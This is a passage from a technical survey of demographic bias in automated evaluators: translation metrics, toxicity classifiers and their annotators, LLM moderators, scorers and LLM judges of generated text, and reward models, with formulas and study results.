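| MetricX 24 XL | 0.970 | 0.999 | 98.5% | 78.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini with a grading prompt | 0.966 | 0.975 | 94.0% | 72.0% |

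The bias persists in a prompted language model from 2025 and varies greatly by language. In Hindi, COMETKiwi 22 did little better than chance.

Most of these ratios differ from 1 by only a few per cent, but when a program chooses between two otherwise identical translations, a consistent gap of any size decides the choice every time. Zaranis and colleagues found that when a metric was used to filter data, feminine translations more often fell below the cut-off. Using a metric to choose the best of several candidate translations improved quality but increased the output's gender bias.

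FairQE itself is a correction that works on top of an existing metric. A language model finds the gendered words and writes alternative versions of the translation, and the metric scores them all. For a source that leaves gender open, the measured bias $b$ is the highest of these scores minus the lowest. A language model also gives its own score, $q_{\text{LLM}}$, after comparing the versions, and the system mixes it with the metric's original score, $q$:

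$$q_{\text{final}}=w\,q_{\text{LLM}}+(1-w)\,q,\qquad w=\frac{5b}{1+5b}.$$

If the versions differ by 0.02, $w$ is about 0.09 and the metric's own score still dominates. When the source specifies gender, $b$ is instead how much higher the metric scored a wrong form than a right one.

With this correction, COMETKiwi 22's ratio for French rose from 0.978 to 0.986, and its accuracy in Hindi rose from 55.3% to 74.0%. The correction used GPT-4.1-mini, which on its own had scored feminine translations 2.5% to 3.4% lower than masculine ones. Because this model is biased itself, the improvement probably comes from making it compare the versions side by side.

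## Toxicity classifiers and the labels they learn from

A toxicity classifier learns what counts as toxic from examples that people have labelled because, unlike a translation metric, it has no source text to compare a comment with. It can become unfair because of which examples its developers collected or how the annotators labelled them.

### Training on human labels

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, describe a typical classifier. They worked at Jigsaw, the Alphabet subsidiary that runs Perspective API, a free service that scores comments for news sites and other platforms. Human raters read 127,820 comments from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles. They marked a comment as toxic if it was rude or unreasonable enough to drive people out of the discussion. A neural network then learned to give each comment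 $x$ a probability $p(x)$ of being toxic. With $y=1$ for toxic comments and $y=0$ for the rest, the usual training loss is

$$-y\log p(x)-(1-y)\log\big(1-p(x)\big).$$

As with reward models, the loss has no term for groups, so the classifier will use a group's name or dialect if it helps predict the label.

The way researchers choose texts to label can create such patterns. Fewer than 3% of tweets are hateful, so labelling a random sample is inefficient. Many researchers therefore collect only tweets that contain words from a list of "hate words", as Rahman, Murthy and colleagues (2021) explain in *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*. Such a dataset misses hate expressed in other words, and its hateful examples can come from very few people. In one widely used dataset, a single user wrote 96% of the racist tweets. Rahman and colleagues built a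 broader dataset without a word list, and existing detectors were much less accurate on it.

### Identity terms in abusive examples

Early classifiers trained on the Wikipedia comments gave "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score. Dixon and colleagues traced this to the training data, where "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. In their test sample, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the same was true of the training data, the share of comments containing "gay" that were toxic was about

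$$P(\text{toxic}\mid\text{gay})=\frac{0.03\times 0.096}{0.005}\approx 0.58.$$

The same calculation gives about 6% for "heterosexual". A classifier that flagged every comment containing "gay" would be right more than half the time, and the training data had too few harmless uses of the word for the classifier to learn to distinguish them from toxic ones.

To correct this, the researchers added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the most affected terms. They tested the result on 77,000 sentences made from templates, such as "I am a [identity] person, ask me anything", half of them toxic. The false-positive rate, FPR, is the share of harmless texts that a classifier flags. For each identity term $t$, they compared the rate with the overall one and added up the differences:

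$$\sum_{t}\big|\text{FPR}-\text{FPR}_t\big|.$$

The sum fell by 29%. Adding the same number of randomly chosen Wikipedia passages raised it by 5%, so the extra data alone did not explain the improvement. On ordinary comments, the classifier still ranked a toxic comment above a harmless one about 96% of the time. The repair barely reduced this accuracy, but it left most of the disparity in place, and it works only for terms that developers think to check.

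Dixon and colleagues also point out that the same biased score can have opposite effects. If a website deletes comments with high scores, it silences people who write the word "gay". If moderators review every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, harmless comments containing "gay" may appear sooner than others.

### Dialect and the annotators

A balanced set of identity terms doesn't help if the labels are skewed. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) studied two collections of tweets labelled by crowd workers. The Davidson dataset has 24,783 tweets, collected with a list of hate terms and labelled hate speech, offensive or neither. The Founta dataset has 99,996 tweets labelled hateful, abusive, spam or none. Sap and colleagues estimated the probability that each tweet was in African American English (AAE), using a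 program that had learned from tweets' locations and census data which words are typical of AAE. This probability had a correlation of 0.42 with the "offensive" label in the Davidson dataset and 0.35 with the "abusive" label in the Founta dataset.

Classifiers trained on these labels showed the same pattern. On a separate set of 56 million tweets, they labelled AAE tweets as offensive or abusive about twice as often as tweets in white-aligned English (39% against 19% when trained on the Davidson labels, 25% against 11% when trained on the Founta labels). Among tweets by survey participants who had stated their race, those by African American authors were 1.5 times as likely as those by white authors to be labelled "offensive".

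These differences in rates could reflect differences in what people wrote. Sap and colleagues assumed that the average tweet is equally toxic in both dialects, but acknowledged that they had not tested this. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, partly addressed the problem. They trained a simple word-counting classifier on each of five datasets, including the one Davidson had helped create, and compared "black-aligned" with "white-aligned" tweets. In nine of eleven comparisons, the classifiers gave black-aligned tweets the negative label significantly more often, up to 2.65 times as often. The only significant gap in the other direction was for one classifier's racism label, which it gave to at most 0.3% of tweets.

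Davidson and colleagues had expected white-aligned tweets to contain more hate speech, since African Americans are often its targets. They then compared only tweets containing the same word, such as a reclaimed form of the n-word, which was 15 times as common in black-aligned tweets. In most cases the gap between the two groups shrank but did not disappear, so vocabulary explains only part of it.

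An experiment by Sap and colleagues provides more direct evidence about the labels. Crowd workers, split into three groups, rated 1,351 tweets. One group saw only the tweet, a second also saw its likely dialect, and a third was asked to consider the author's likely race. The table shows how often workers answered "yes" for AAE tweets.

| What workers were told | Offensive to anyone | Offensive to the worker |
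|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 42.5% | 26.9% |
| Likely dialect | 33.1% | 23.2% |
| Author's likely race | 30.1% | 18.0% |

All the reductions were statistically significant except the effect of dialect on what workers themselves found offensive. The tweets were the same, so the difference came from the instructions. The experiment cannot establish which answers were right. Some workers may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. Of all the workers, 75% were white.

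### Good accuracy, unequal errors

On the Davidson dataset, the classifier was more accurate for AAE tweets (94.3%) than for white-aligned ones (87.5%). But among tweets that annotators had not found offensive, it mislabelled 46.3% of the AAE tweets and 9.0% of the white-aligned ones. In an invented example of how this can happen, groups A and B each post 1,000 comments, of which 100 are toxic.

| Comments | Flagged | Not flagged |
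|---|---|---|
| Group A, toxic | 45 | 55 |
| Group A, harmless | 45 | 855 |
| Group B, toxic | 90 | 10 |
| Group B, harmless | 90 | 810 |

The classifier correctly labels 900 comments in each group, so its accuracy is 90% for both. But it flags 10% of group B's harmless comments and 5% of group A's. The accuracies are equal because it raises 45 more false alarms in B but misses 45 more toxic comments in A.

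The high share of toxic labels in the Davidson dataset added to the effect. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, found that 97% of the AAE tweets in the dataset's test set were labeled toxic. A classifier that flagged every AAE tweet would be 97% accurate on those tweets but have a false-positive rate of 100%.

### What annotators believe

In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) studied how ratings vary with the people who give them. In one study, 641 Americans rated the same 15 posts; in another, 173 people rated 571 posts, with six ratings per post. Participants also answered questions about their politics, racial attitudes and views on free speech.

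Raters' beliefs mattered most for posts hostile to Black people. In the larger group of raters, people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to rate such posts as racist (correlation of −0.57) and slightly more likely to rate AAE posts as racist (correlation of 0.09). In the second study, conservative raters found AAE posts somewhat more offensive and more racist. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, Black and white raters did not differ significantly in how offensive they found AAE. Recruiting more Black annotators may therefore not be enough to remove the dialect bias.

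The same study compared Perspective's scores with the ratings of different people. For anti-Black posts, the scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs and at 0.17 with those of people who scored low. This difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and the researchers called the analysis a pilot. It still illustrates how a classifier reflects some people's judgment, with no record of whose, when developers average all ratings into one label.

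### Training a classifier to ignore dialect

Relabelling a large dataset is expensive. Xia and colleagues tried to reduce the bias without changing the labels, using adversarial training. Their system has three parts. An encoder $H$ turns a tweet into a vector, a classifier $C$ predicts toxicity from the vector, and an adversary $D$ tries to tell from the same vector whether the tweet is in AAE. After ordinary training, two steps alternate. First the adversary learns to detect the dialect. Then the encoder and classifier learn to lower

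$$\alpha\,L\big(C(H(x)),y\big)+(1-\alpha)\,L\big(D(H(x)),0.5\big),$$

where $L$ is the prediction loss, $y$ the toxicity label and $\alpha$ a weight, set to 0.05. The first term rewards correct toxicity labels. The second rewards vectors that leave the adversary guessing at 50–50.

The researchers measured false positives for the "abusive" or "offensive" label on AAE tweets from each dataset and on 20,000 other AAE tweets they assumed were harmless.

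| Training data | AAE tweets tested | False positives before | False positives after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founta | same dataset | 20.9% | 17.7% |
| Founta | 20,000 others | 16.4% | 14.3% |
| Davidson | same dataset | 38.3% | 42.6% |
| Davidson | 20,000 others | 23.7% | 24.3% |

On the Founta data, the method lowered the false positive rate by two to three percentage points and accuracy by about one point (from 81.2% to 80.3%). On the Davidson data, it lowered accuracy slightly more and increased false positives. Xia and colleagues attribute this failure to the test set, which contained only 49 AAE tweets labeled harmless. That doesn't explain why results also failed to improve on the 20,000 other tweets. A likelier reason is that almost every AAE example in the training data was also labeled toxic, so the model had few examples of harmless AAE to learn from. Even on the Founta data, most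 of the false positives remained, and toxicity detection deteriorated sharply with longer training.

### Commercial services in 2024

Developers had known about both problems for years by the time Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues audited five commercial services for *Lost in Moderation* (2025). Between March and August 2024, they sent about five million queries to Perspective and to moderation tools from OpenAI, Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

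In a counterfactual test, researchers replaced the name of a dominant group with that of a marginalised one in otherwise identical sentences. The word "gay" raised toxicity scores by 0.24 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The effect varied widely by group and tool. Terms for Latino people often lowered the score, and OpenAI's tool showed the least bias overall. On one dataset, Google's tool flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless. The researchers also found dialect, reclaimed slurs and replies that opposed hate speech in a sample of false positives they examined by hand.

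The same services missed hate that used no slurs or group names. In a dataset of mostly implicit, machine-written hate, Perspective flagged only 1.2% of the harmless texts but missed 75.4% of the hateful ones. In a dataset of short, explicit social media posts, it flagged 42.3% of the harmless texts. The missed hate in the first dataset was partly due to Perspective's threshold, since it ranked hateful texts above harmless ones 83% of the time. Lowering the threshold would catch more hateful texts but also flag more harmless ones.

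### Language models as moderators

Perspective will close on December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and many platforms are turning to language models. Some of these models take the moderation policy as part of the prompt, so a platform can in principle correct an unfair rule by rewriting it.

Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested this on reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves to express pride or friendship. Their 300 posts covered three slurs, and at least five members of the relevant community had judged each post. The researchers compared these judgments with those of four general language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and a 7B model they call WildChat), four moderation models (OpenAI's Omni-Moderation, LlamaGuard 3, ShieldGemma and WildGuard) and Perspective.

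Agreement, measured with Cohen's kappa (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance), ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 across all three slurs. For the n-word, no system exceeded 0.04, with or without extra instructions. WildGuard, which its developers designed for chatbot requests rather than social media posts, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful.

Adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt helped GPT-4o, Omni-Moderation, Gemma 2 and ShieldGemma, but made Llama 3.1 and WildChat worse. ShieldGemma improved largely because it rated both kinds of use as less likely to be violations. The average probability it assigned fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones, so it may also miss more real abuse. Most of these models date from 2024, and newer ones may respond better to instructions.

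There is a similar divide between languages. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, ran five open systems on test sentences in eleven languages. They counted how often each system flagged harmless sentences that resemble hate, and how often it missed hate expressed without slurs or insults. They also measured ranking, which is how often a system scored a hateful sentence above a harmless one (0.5 is chance). The table gives results for two moderation models from 2025. The last column gives the accuracy of individual native speakers, averaged over hateful and harmless sentences.

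| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: flagged, missed | Ranking | PolyGuard: flagged, missed | Ranking | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26%, 9% | 0.84 | 61%, 1% | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Spanish | 31%, 9% | 0.81 | 64%, 4% | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Arabic | 29%, 63% | 0.59 | 69%, 16% | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Hindi in Latin script | 20%, 77% | 0.54 | 57%, 40% | 0.54 | 0.92 |

Both models missed more hate in Hindi than in any other language. They also flagged the fewest harmless sentences in Hindi, so a report of false positives alone would make Hindi speakers look the best treated. The gap between languages was also wider with the more capable model. Compared with a much smaller Qwen3Guard model, the 8B version raised the average ranking score from 0.65 to 0.81 in nine languages, but only from 0.55 to 0.59 in Arabic and not at all in Hindi.

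The sentences were artificial, and both models were built to screen requests to chatbots. All three researchers are affiliated with a company that sells the approach they recommend, detection based on behaviour instead of vocabulary. Their experiment shows that the existing systems do worse than native speakers, but it does not test whether their alternative would do better.

Cultural differences also cause errors within a single language. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes, in which a toxicity service rated the accounts of many prominent American drag queens as more toxic than those of white nationalists. Drag queens often trade mock insults in a friendly way, to learn to cope with hostility, but the service scored the insults without that context.

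Dialect bias can also affect the filters that developers apply to language models' training text. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports, from earlier research, that such filters remove a disproportionate amount of AAE, which makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in major training datasets. Those percentages don't show how much the filters removed, since the original collections may have contained little AAE. But a model trained on these datasets has few examples of the dialect's ordinary, harmless use. The paper also notes that reward models often give AAE lower scores.

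## Measuring bias in generated text with automatic scorers

Researchers also use toxicity classifiers and similar programs as measuring instruments, to find out whether a language model writes worse things about some groups than about others. They start with prompts that differ only in the group named, such as "The woman worked as" and "The man worked as". The model continues each prompt many times, because its output varies from run to run. An automatic scorer rates every continuation, and the researchers compare the averages:

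$$\hat{G}=\bar{s}_A-\bar{s}_B.$$

Here $\bar{s}_A$ is the average score of the continuations about group A. A gap of zero is demographic parity applied to a model's text about people rather than to decisions about them.

### Sentiment and regard

In *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019) tested the small version of OpenAI's GPT-2 and an older Google language model. They wrote ten sentence openings, five about respect ("was known for") and five about occupation ("worked as"). Each opening named a woman, a man, or a Black, white, gay or straight person. They collected 500 continuations for each group with each type of opening.

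Sentiment analysers, the obvious choice for this job, rate how positive or negative a text is, which can differ from the impression it gives of a person. "XYZ was a pimp and her friend was happy" has positive sentiment but gives a bad impression of XYZ, while "XYZ, known for his kindness, had died alone" has negative sentiment but gives a good one. Sheng and colleagues therefore defined a new measure, regard, which is how positively or negatively a text leads readers to see the group it mentions.

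Three annotators rated 360 continuations for both sentiment and regard. The researchers had replaced mentions of the group with "XYZ" so that the annotators' views of the group would not affect the ratings. The table shows how closely regard matched the annotators' sentiment ratings and the sentiment scores from VADER, a common rule-based analyser.

| Correlation between | Respect | Occupation |
|---|---|---|
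| People's sentiment and regard ratings | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| VADER's sentiment scores and people's regard ratings | 0.69 | 0.54 |

Sentiment is a worse substitute for regard in sentences about jobs, which usually have neutral wording even when the job has low status.

Sheng and colleagues then trained a regard classifier by fine-tuning BERT on 212 of the rated texts. It classified nearly 80% of 30 held-out texts correctly, but with so few texts, its true accuracy could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower. By this measure, GPT-2 wrote more negatively about Black people than white people, and about gay people than straight people, after both types of opening. It wrote more negatively about men than women after the respect openings, but the reverse was true after the occupation openings, where "prostitute" was a frequent continuation for women. The gaps in negative scores were wider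 for regard than for sentiment, and the researchers concluded that sentiment may understate bias. However, bias in the regard classifier could also have widened the gaps.

### Prompts from Wikipedia

Hand-written prompts may misrepresent how a model responds to ordinary text. *BOLD* (Dhamala, Krishna and colleagues, 2021) instead uses the first six to nine words of English Wikipedia sentences, such as "A flight nurse is a registered". The dataset covers 43 groups in five domains.

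| Domain | Groups | Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Profession | 18 | 10,195 |
| Race | 4 | 7,657 |
| Gender | 2 | 3,204 |
| Political ideology | 12 | 1,984 |
| Religious and spiritual belief | 7 | 639 |

All the gender prompts are about actors, so that differences between professions do not distort the comparison. For every domain except profession, the researchers measured sentiment, toxicity and the emotions the words convey. They measured regard only for men and women and for African and European Americans, because the training data for Sheng's classifier covered few other groups.

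For professions, they measured whether the continuation leaned male or female. One method counts words such as "he" and "she". Another uses word embeddings that Bolukbasi's method had repaired. It gives each word a polarity $b_i$, the cosine between the word's vector and the direction from "he" to "she", and combines them as

$$\frac{\sum_i \operatorname{sgn}(b_i)\,b_i^2}{\sum_i |b_i|}.$$

The squares keep neutral words from canceling the effect of a gendered one on the score. If one word has a polarity of 0.8 and nine others have 0.02, the plain average is about 0.10, but this formula gives 0.66. That score is above the cut-off of 0.25, so the text counts as female.

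Dhamala and colleagues tested GPT-2, BERT and three settings of CTRL, a model that imitates particular kinds of source text. The weighted formula classed 133 of GPT-2's continuations about science and technology jobs as leaning male and 19 as leaning female. For healthcare, the counts were 31 and 63. Across all the models and the original Wikipedia sentences, 8.2% of texts about African Americans had negative sentiment, compared with 7.5% for European Americans, 7.0% for Hispanic Americans and 4.9% for Asian Americans.

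The Wikipedia sentences showed similar biases, so the researchers warn against treating them as a fair baseline. *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) also lists the dependence on Wikipedia and on English among BOLD's main weaknesses. Some groups have very few prompts. Hinduism had the lowest share of negative texts, 1.38%, but it had only 12 prompts. With one text per prompt from each of five model settings and from Wikipedia, there were 72 texts, so 1.38% corresponds to one negative text.

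### The scorer's share of the gap

The scorer is itself an automated evaluator and may favour a group. Let $t$ be the average score that a group's texts deserve and $b$ the scorer's average error on them. The measured gap is then

$$\hat{G}=(t_A-t_B)+(b_A-b_B).$$

The first bracket is the generator's bias, and the second is the scorer's. Suppose a scorer marks every text about group B down by 5 points on a scale of 0 to 100.

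| Deserved scores (A, B) | Measured scores (A, B) | True gap | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70, 70 | 70, 65 | 0 | 5 |
| 70, 65 | 70, 60 | 5 | 10 |
| 70, 75 | 70, 70 | −5 | 0 |

If a scorer rates texts about group B less favorably than equally good texts about group A, a model that treats both groups alike appears biased against B, and a model that writes worse texts about A can appear fair. Generating more text reduces random variation but doesn't correct the scorer's error.

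Comparing two models with the same scorer is safer than measuring one model's gap alone. If the scorer overstates both models' gaps by 5 points, subtracting one gap from the other removes the error. But the error often depends on the text. For example, a toxicity classifier that overrates the toxicity of text containing the word "gay" distorts the results most for a model that uses the word often.

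Dhamala and colleagues tried to remove the scorer's bias by hiding the group. Before scoring, they replaced people's names with "Person" and the names of professions, religions and ideologies with "XYZ". They acknowledge that other words can still reveal the group. Hiding the group can also hide harm, because a remark that someone is good at maths then looks like simple praise, even when it repeats a stereotype about Asian Americans.

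Errors matter even when they affect both groups equally. If a toxicity classifier misses a third of the toxic texts about each group and makes no false alarms, a true gap of 6 points shrinks to 4. Dhamala and colleagues compared their scorers with crowd workers' majority judgments. The correlation was 0.92 for the weighted gender formula, but only 0.58 for toxicity and 0.52 for sentiment. The toxicity classifier missed a third of the texts that people found toxic, and people agreed with only 46% of VADER's negative labels. Small gaps are therefore hard to interpret, such as the one between the 6.9% of texts about men and the 4.7% of texts about women that VADER labeled negative. The agreement figures also pool the groups, so they don't show whether VADER wrongly labeled texts about one group negative more often.

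A counterfactual test of the scorer can show how much of the measured gap comes from the scorer. Subtracting that amount is a reasonable correction if the scorer makes similar errors on the test texts and the generated texts.

### What the scores are supposed to show

An accurate scorer is of little use if nobody has defined the harm it measures. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 146 papers on bias in language technology. Thirty gave allocative harm, such as lost jobs, as a motive, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. Another 23 gave a vague motive or none at all.

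The word "bias" also covered very different problems. Researchers had used "racial bias" both for embeddings that place African American names near unpleasant words and for toxicity classifiers that penalise AAE. The first problem concerns the people a text mentions, and the second concerns the people who write it. Blodgett and colleagues criticise some influential work on this point, including that of Brunet and colleagues, who had warned of "problematic biases" in hiring tools without explaining what these would be or whom they would hurt.

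They ask researchers to state which behaviour is harmful, how, to whom and why. They also want researchers to work with affected communities and to treat demeaning portrayal as a harm in its own right, instead of justifying its study by imagined effects on hiring.

*Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon* (Blodgett et al., 2021) catalogs pitfalls in the test items of fairness benchmarks. The benchmarks consisted of paired sentences, and it was often unclear what the difference within a pair was meant to measure. Automatically collected items can simply be irrelevant. While building BOLD, Dhamala and colleagues found that Wikipedia's material on statisticians could lead to sentences about the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and they had to filter such text out.

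In *Societal Biases in Language Generation*, Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2021) followed the advice to name the harms. Their survey divides the field by task into systems that continue a text, such as chatbots, and systems that transform one, such as translation systems. It also separates bias against the people a text describes, the people who write it and the people who receive it. Most studies had measured only bias against the people described. The survey lists vulnerability as a harm alongside representational and allocative harm, as when generated misinformation makes a group easier to manipulate. They acknowledge that the extent of representational harm is hard to measure, so naming the harm did not by itself produce a better scorer.

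The survey also distinguishes measures that report each group's scores from those that reduce all differences to one number, with zero as the target. A single number makes systems easier to compare, but it can hide which group is worse off.

An experiment in the survey shows that single-number bias measures can also give better scores to text that is less varied. Sheng and colleagues generated text from GPT, GPT-2 and XLNet, changing only the rule for choosing the next word. Beam search, which keeps the most probable sequences, produced the least varied text and had the least bias on these measures. If a model writes much the same thing about everyone, such measures have few differences to detect. Comparing two models is therefore unreliable unless both use the same rule.

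### LLM judges as scorers

An LLM judge can sensibly compare two business plans or two bedtime stories, which a classifier trained on a few hundred sentences cannot do. Researchers can also give the judge a written definition of the harm they want to detect. OpenAI used this approach to study whether ChatGPT treats users differently based on their names. ChatGPT can store a user's name, and in 2024 it had access to the name in about 15% of chats.

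In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) gave the same opening messages to six OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview, while varying the user's stored name. Most of the analysis used 1.1 million real messages, sorted into 66 tasks. GPT-4o compared pairs of responses and judged whether giving one to a woman and the other to a man would represent a harmful stereotype.

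Chatbots vary their answers, so some pairs will look stereotyped by chance. One real user asked for "5 simple projects for ece", which could mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. If women and men each get education projects half the time, 25% of pairs will give education to the woman and engineering to the man, and another 25% will do the reverse. The study therefore subtracts the reverse rate from the forward rate:

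$$H=P(\text{forward})-P(\text{reverse}).$$

In this example $H$ is zero. If women got education projects 50% of the time and men 10%, the forward rate would be 0.5 × 0.9 = 45%, the reverse rate would be 0.5 × 0.1 = 5%, and $H$ would be 40%.

For gender, $H$ was below 0.1% on random English chats for every model. Story writing produced the highest rate, just over 2% with GPT-3.5 Turbo, while the other models stayed below 1% on all tasks. In the four models tested before and after reinforcement learning, bias was roughly 3 to 12 times lower afterward. The study found no significant difference in response quality by gender or race. Ratings for racial stereotypes were generally lower than those for gender.

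An early version of the study shows how badly a scorer can distort such results. When the researchers told GPT-4o which group had received which response, it called almost every difference a harmful stereotype. It often did so again after they swapped the groups, even though the two verdicts could not both be right. They solved this by withholding that information and asking GPT-4o which response would stereotypically go to which group. They also presented each pair of responses in both orders and averaged the results.

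The researchers then compared GPT-4o's ratings with those of crowd workers. In each race comparison, half the workers came from each of the two groups. The last column shows how often the model and the average person agreed on the direction of the stereotype. This figure is less informative for pairs with almost no stereotype, where the direction hardly matters.

| Groups compared | Correlation with people | Same direction |
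|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 0.86 | 90.3% |
| Asian and white | 0.75 | 68.0% |
| Black and white | 0.67 | 74.0% |
| Hispanic and white | 0.34 | 41.8% |

The gender ratings are good evidence, but the 50 pairs in that comparison covered the whole range of ratings. In ordinary chats, nearly all pairs would score close to zero, and correlations tend to be lower when scores vary so little. The low rates of racial stereotyping are less reassuring, especially for Hispanic names, because GPT-4o may have missed stereotypes that people would notice.

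Eloundou and colleagues conclude that judges from other companies did not agree with people substantially better than GPT-4o did. That holds for most comparisons, but for Hispanic and white names, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had a correlation of 0.69 with people's ratings, twice GPT-4o's. It nearly matched GPT-4o on the other comparisons. The choice of judge can therefore affect how easily an evaluation detects bias against a particular group.

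GPT-4o also agreed only weakly with people on subtler differences. It rated the response to a female name as the simpler one in 52.1% of pairs, but its simplicity ratings had a correlation of only 0.48 with people's. The researchers present these findings as a proof of concept. The method also cannot detect unfairness to users who write differently or ask about different things, because it tests every name with the same message.

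### A judge that knows who is privileged

Older scorers now do little to distinguish leading models. Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, ran 1,000 BOLD prompts on six models from 2025 and 2026: Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, GPT-OSS 120B, Mistral Large 3 and Qwen3-32B. They measured the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring groups in each domain. The gaps in sentiment, regard and toxicity did not differ clearly between any two models. This doesn't show that the models are equally fair, because the sample was small and the highest and lowest of many group averages can be far apart by chance.

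Their own benchmark has 697 scenarios, each with two candidates who have identical qualifications. Candidate A belongs to a privileged group and candidate B to a marginalised one. The model has to predict who is likely to get the better outcome and, in a separate prompt, decide who should. Bhargava and colleagues reason that a model may describe discrimination accurately without practising it. Their main score is

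$$\text{NDS}=\text{NER}-\text{NLR},$$

where NER is the share of decisions that treat the candidates equally and NLR is the share of predictions that do. In criminal justice, Claude Opus 4.6 gave equal outcomes in 100% of decisions and 5% of predictions, for a score of 0.95. GPT-5.5 gave equal outcomes in 100% of both and scored zero, although its decisions were just as equal. The score thus measures how sharply a model separates the two questions, and a low score does not mean that its decisions are unfair. Averages over six domains ranged from −0.14 for GPT-5.5 to 0.55 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. They depend on wording: in a simplified prompt, removing the word "likely" cut GPT-OSS 120B's score from 0.51 to 0.06.

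The benchmark comes with a stated standard, equal treatment of equally qualified people, and an acknowledgement that supporters of affirmative action may reject that standard. This meets one of Blodgett's demands. But at least one published item is faulty. In that item, about content moderation, the two "candidates" are the moderators, while the outcome is what happens to the posts they review. A difference in outcome would not show unequal treatment of marginalised users.

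An LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.8, read each response and recorded which candidate the response favoured. Its prompt said that A was privileged and B marginalised, and that any difference in outcome "reflects demographics alone". One of the researchers labelled 720 responses without seeing the judge's verdicts and agreed with 98.8% of them. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol agreed on 99.2%. However, both used the judge's convention about who was privileged, so their agreement cannot rule out an error that the convention caused in all three.

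The risk is probably smaller here than in OpenAI's early trials. Deciding who got the interview is easier than deciding whether a difference is a harmful stereotype, and Bhargava and colleagues argue that the labels do not change whom a response favours. The disagreements were few, but most were about whether a response favoured anyone, and a hint could sway a judge on that question. The researchers could have avoided the problem by hiding the demographics from the judge, asking only whether A or B did better, and adding the group labels afterwards.

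The claim that differences reflect demographics alone turned out to be false for another reason. The main runs always listed candidate A first, so the researchers repeated all 697 scenarios in the opposite order. They scored direction from +1, if every unequal decision favoured the privileged candidate, to −1, if every one favoured the marginalised candidate. If $d_1$ is the result with the privileged candidate first and $d_2$ the result with the marginalised candidate first, the effects of group and position are

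$$\text{group}=\frac{d_1+d_2}{2},\qquad \text{position}=\frac{d_1-d_2}{2}.$$

In hiring decisions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored +0.68 in the original order and −0.91 in the reverse. The group effect is therefore about −0.11, a slight lean towards the marginalised candidate, and the position effect is 0.80. A test using only the original order would have made Sonnet appear to favour privileged applicants strongly, even if the judge had labelled every response correctly.

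All six models favoured the first-listed candidate in hiring, and all leaned towards the marginalised candidate when Bhargava and colleagues averaged the two orders. The main scores were more stable. Reversing the order changed each model's average NDS by at most 0.15 and did not change the models' ranking.

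## Group bias in reward models

Developers train language models to earn high rewards, so a biased reward model can change the language model itself, whereas a biased scorer only misleads researchers about it. Researchers have tested many reward models for group preferences, but few have checked whether those preferences carry over to the language models trained on their rewards.

### From raters' choices to the model's answers

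The loss that trains a reward model comes from a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If $r(x,a)$ is the score of answer $a$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a person prefers $a$ to $b$ is

$$P(a\succ b\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,a)-r(x,b)\big).$$

The loss, called the Bradley-Terry loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that this formula gives to the person's actual choice.

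Suppose $a$ and $b$ are equally good, but $a$ has some irrelevant feature and raters choose it with frequency $p$. Writing $d$ for the difference $r(x,a)-r(x,b)$, the average loss is

$$-p\log\sigma(d)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-d),$$

which is lowest when $\sigma(d)=p$, or

$$d=\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If raters choose $a$ 60% of the time, their slight preference gives the feature a bonus of $d$, which is about 0.41 points.

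Reinforcement learning then looks for a language model $\pi$ with a high average reward, minus a penalty of $\beta$ times its distance from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best possible solution is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the starting model writes $a$ and $b$ equally often. With $\beta=1$, the bonus of 0.41 makes the trained model choose $a$ over $b$ 60% of the time, just as the raters did. With $\beta=0.1$, it chooses $a$ 98% of the time. Real training usually stops before it reaches this optimum, but a weak penalty can still turn a slight preference among raters into a strong habit in the model.

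The formula also shows why adding the same amount to every answer to one prompt has no effect on training: $Z(x)$ absorbs it.

### Adding one sentence to an answer

In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models give answers higher scores for identity cues. They made two copies of an answer and put "I am a woman." before one and "I am a man." before the other. A reward model that scored only the content would prefer each copy about half the time.

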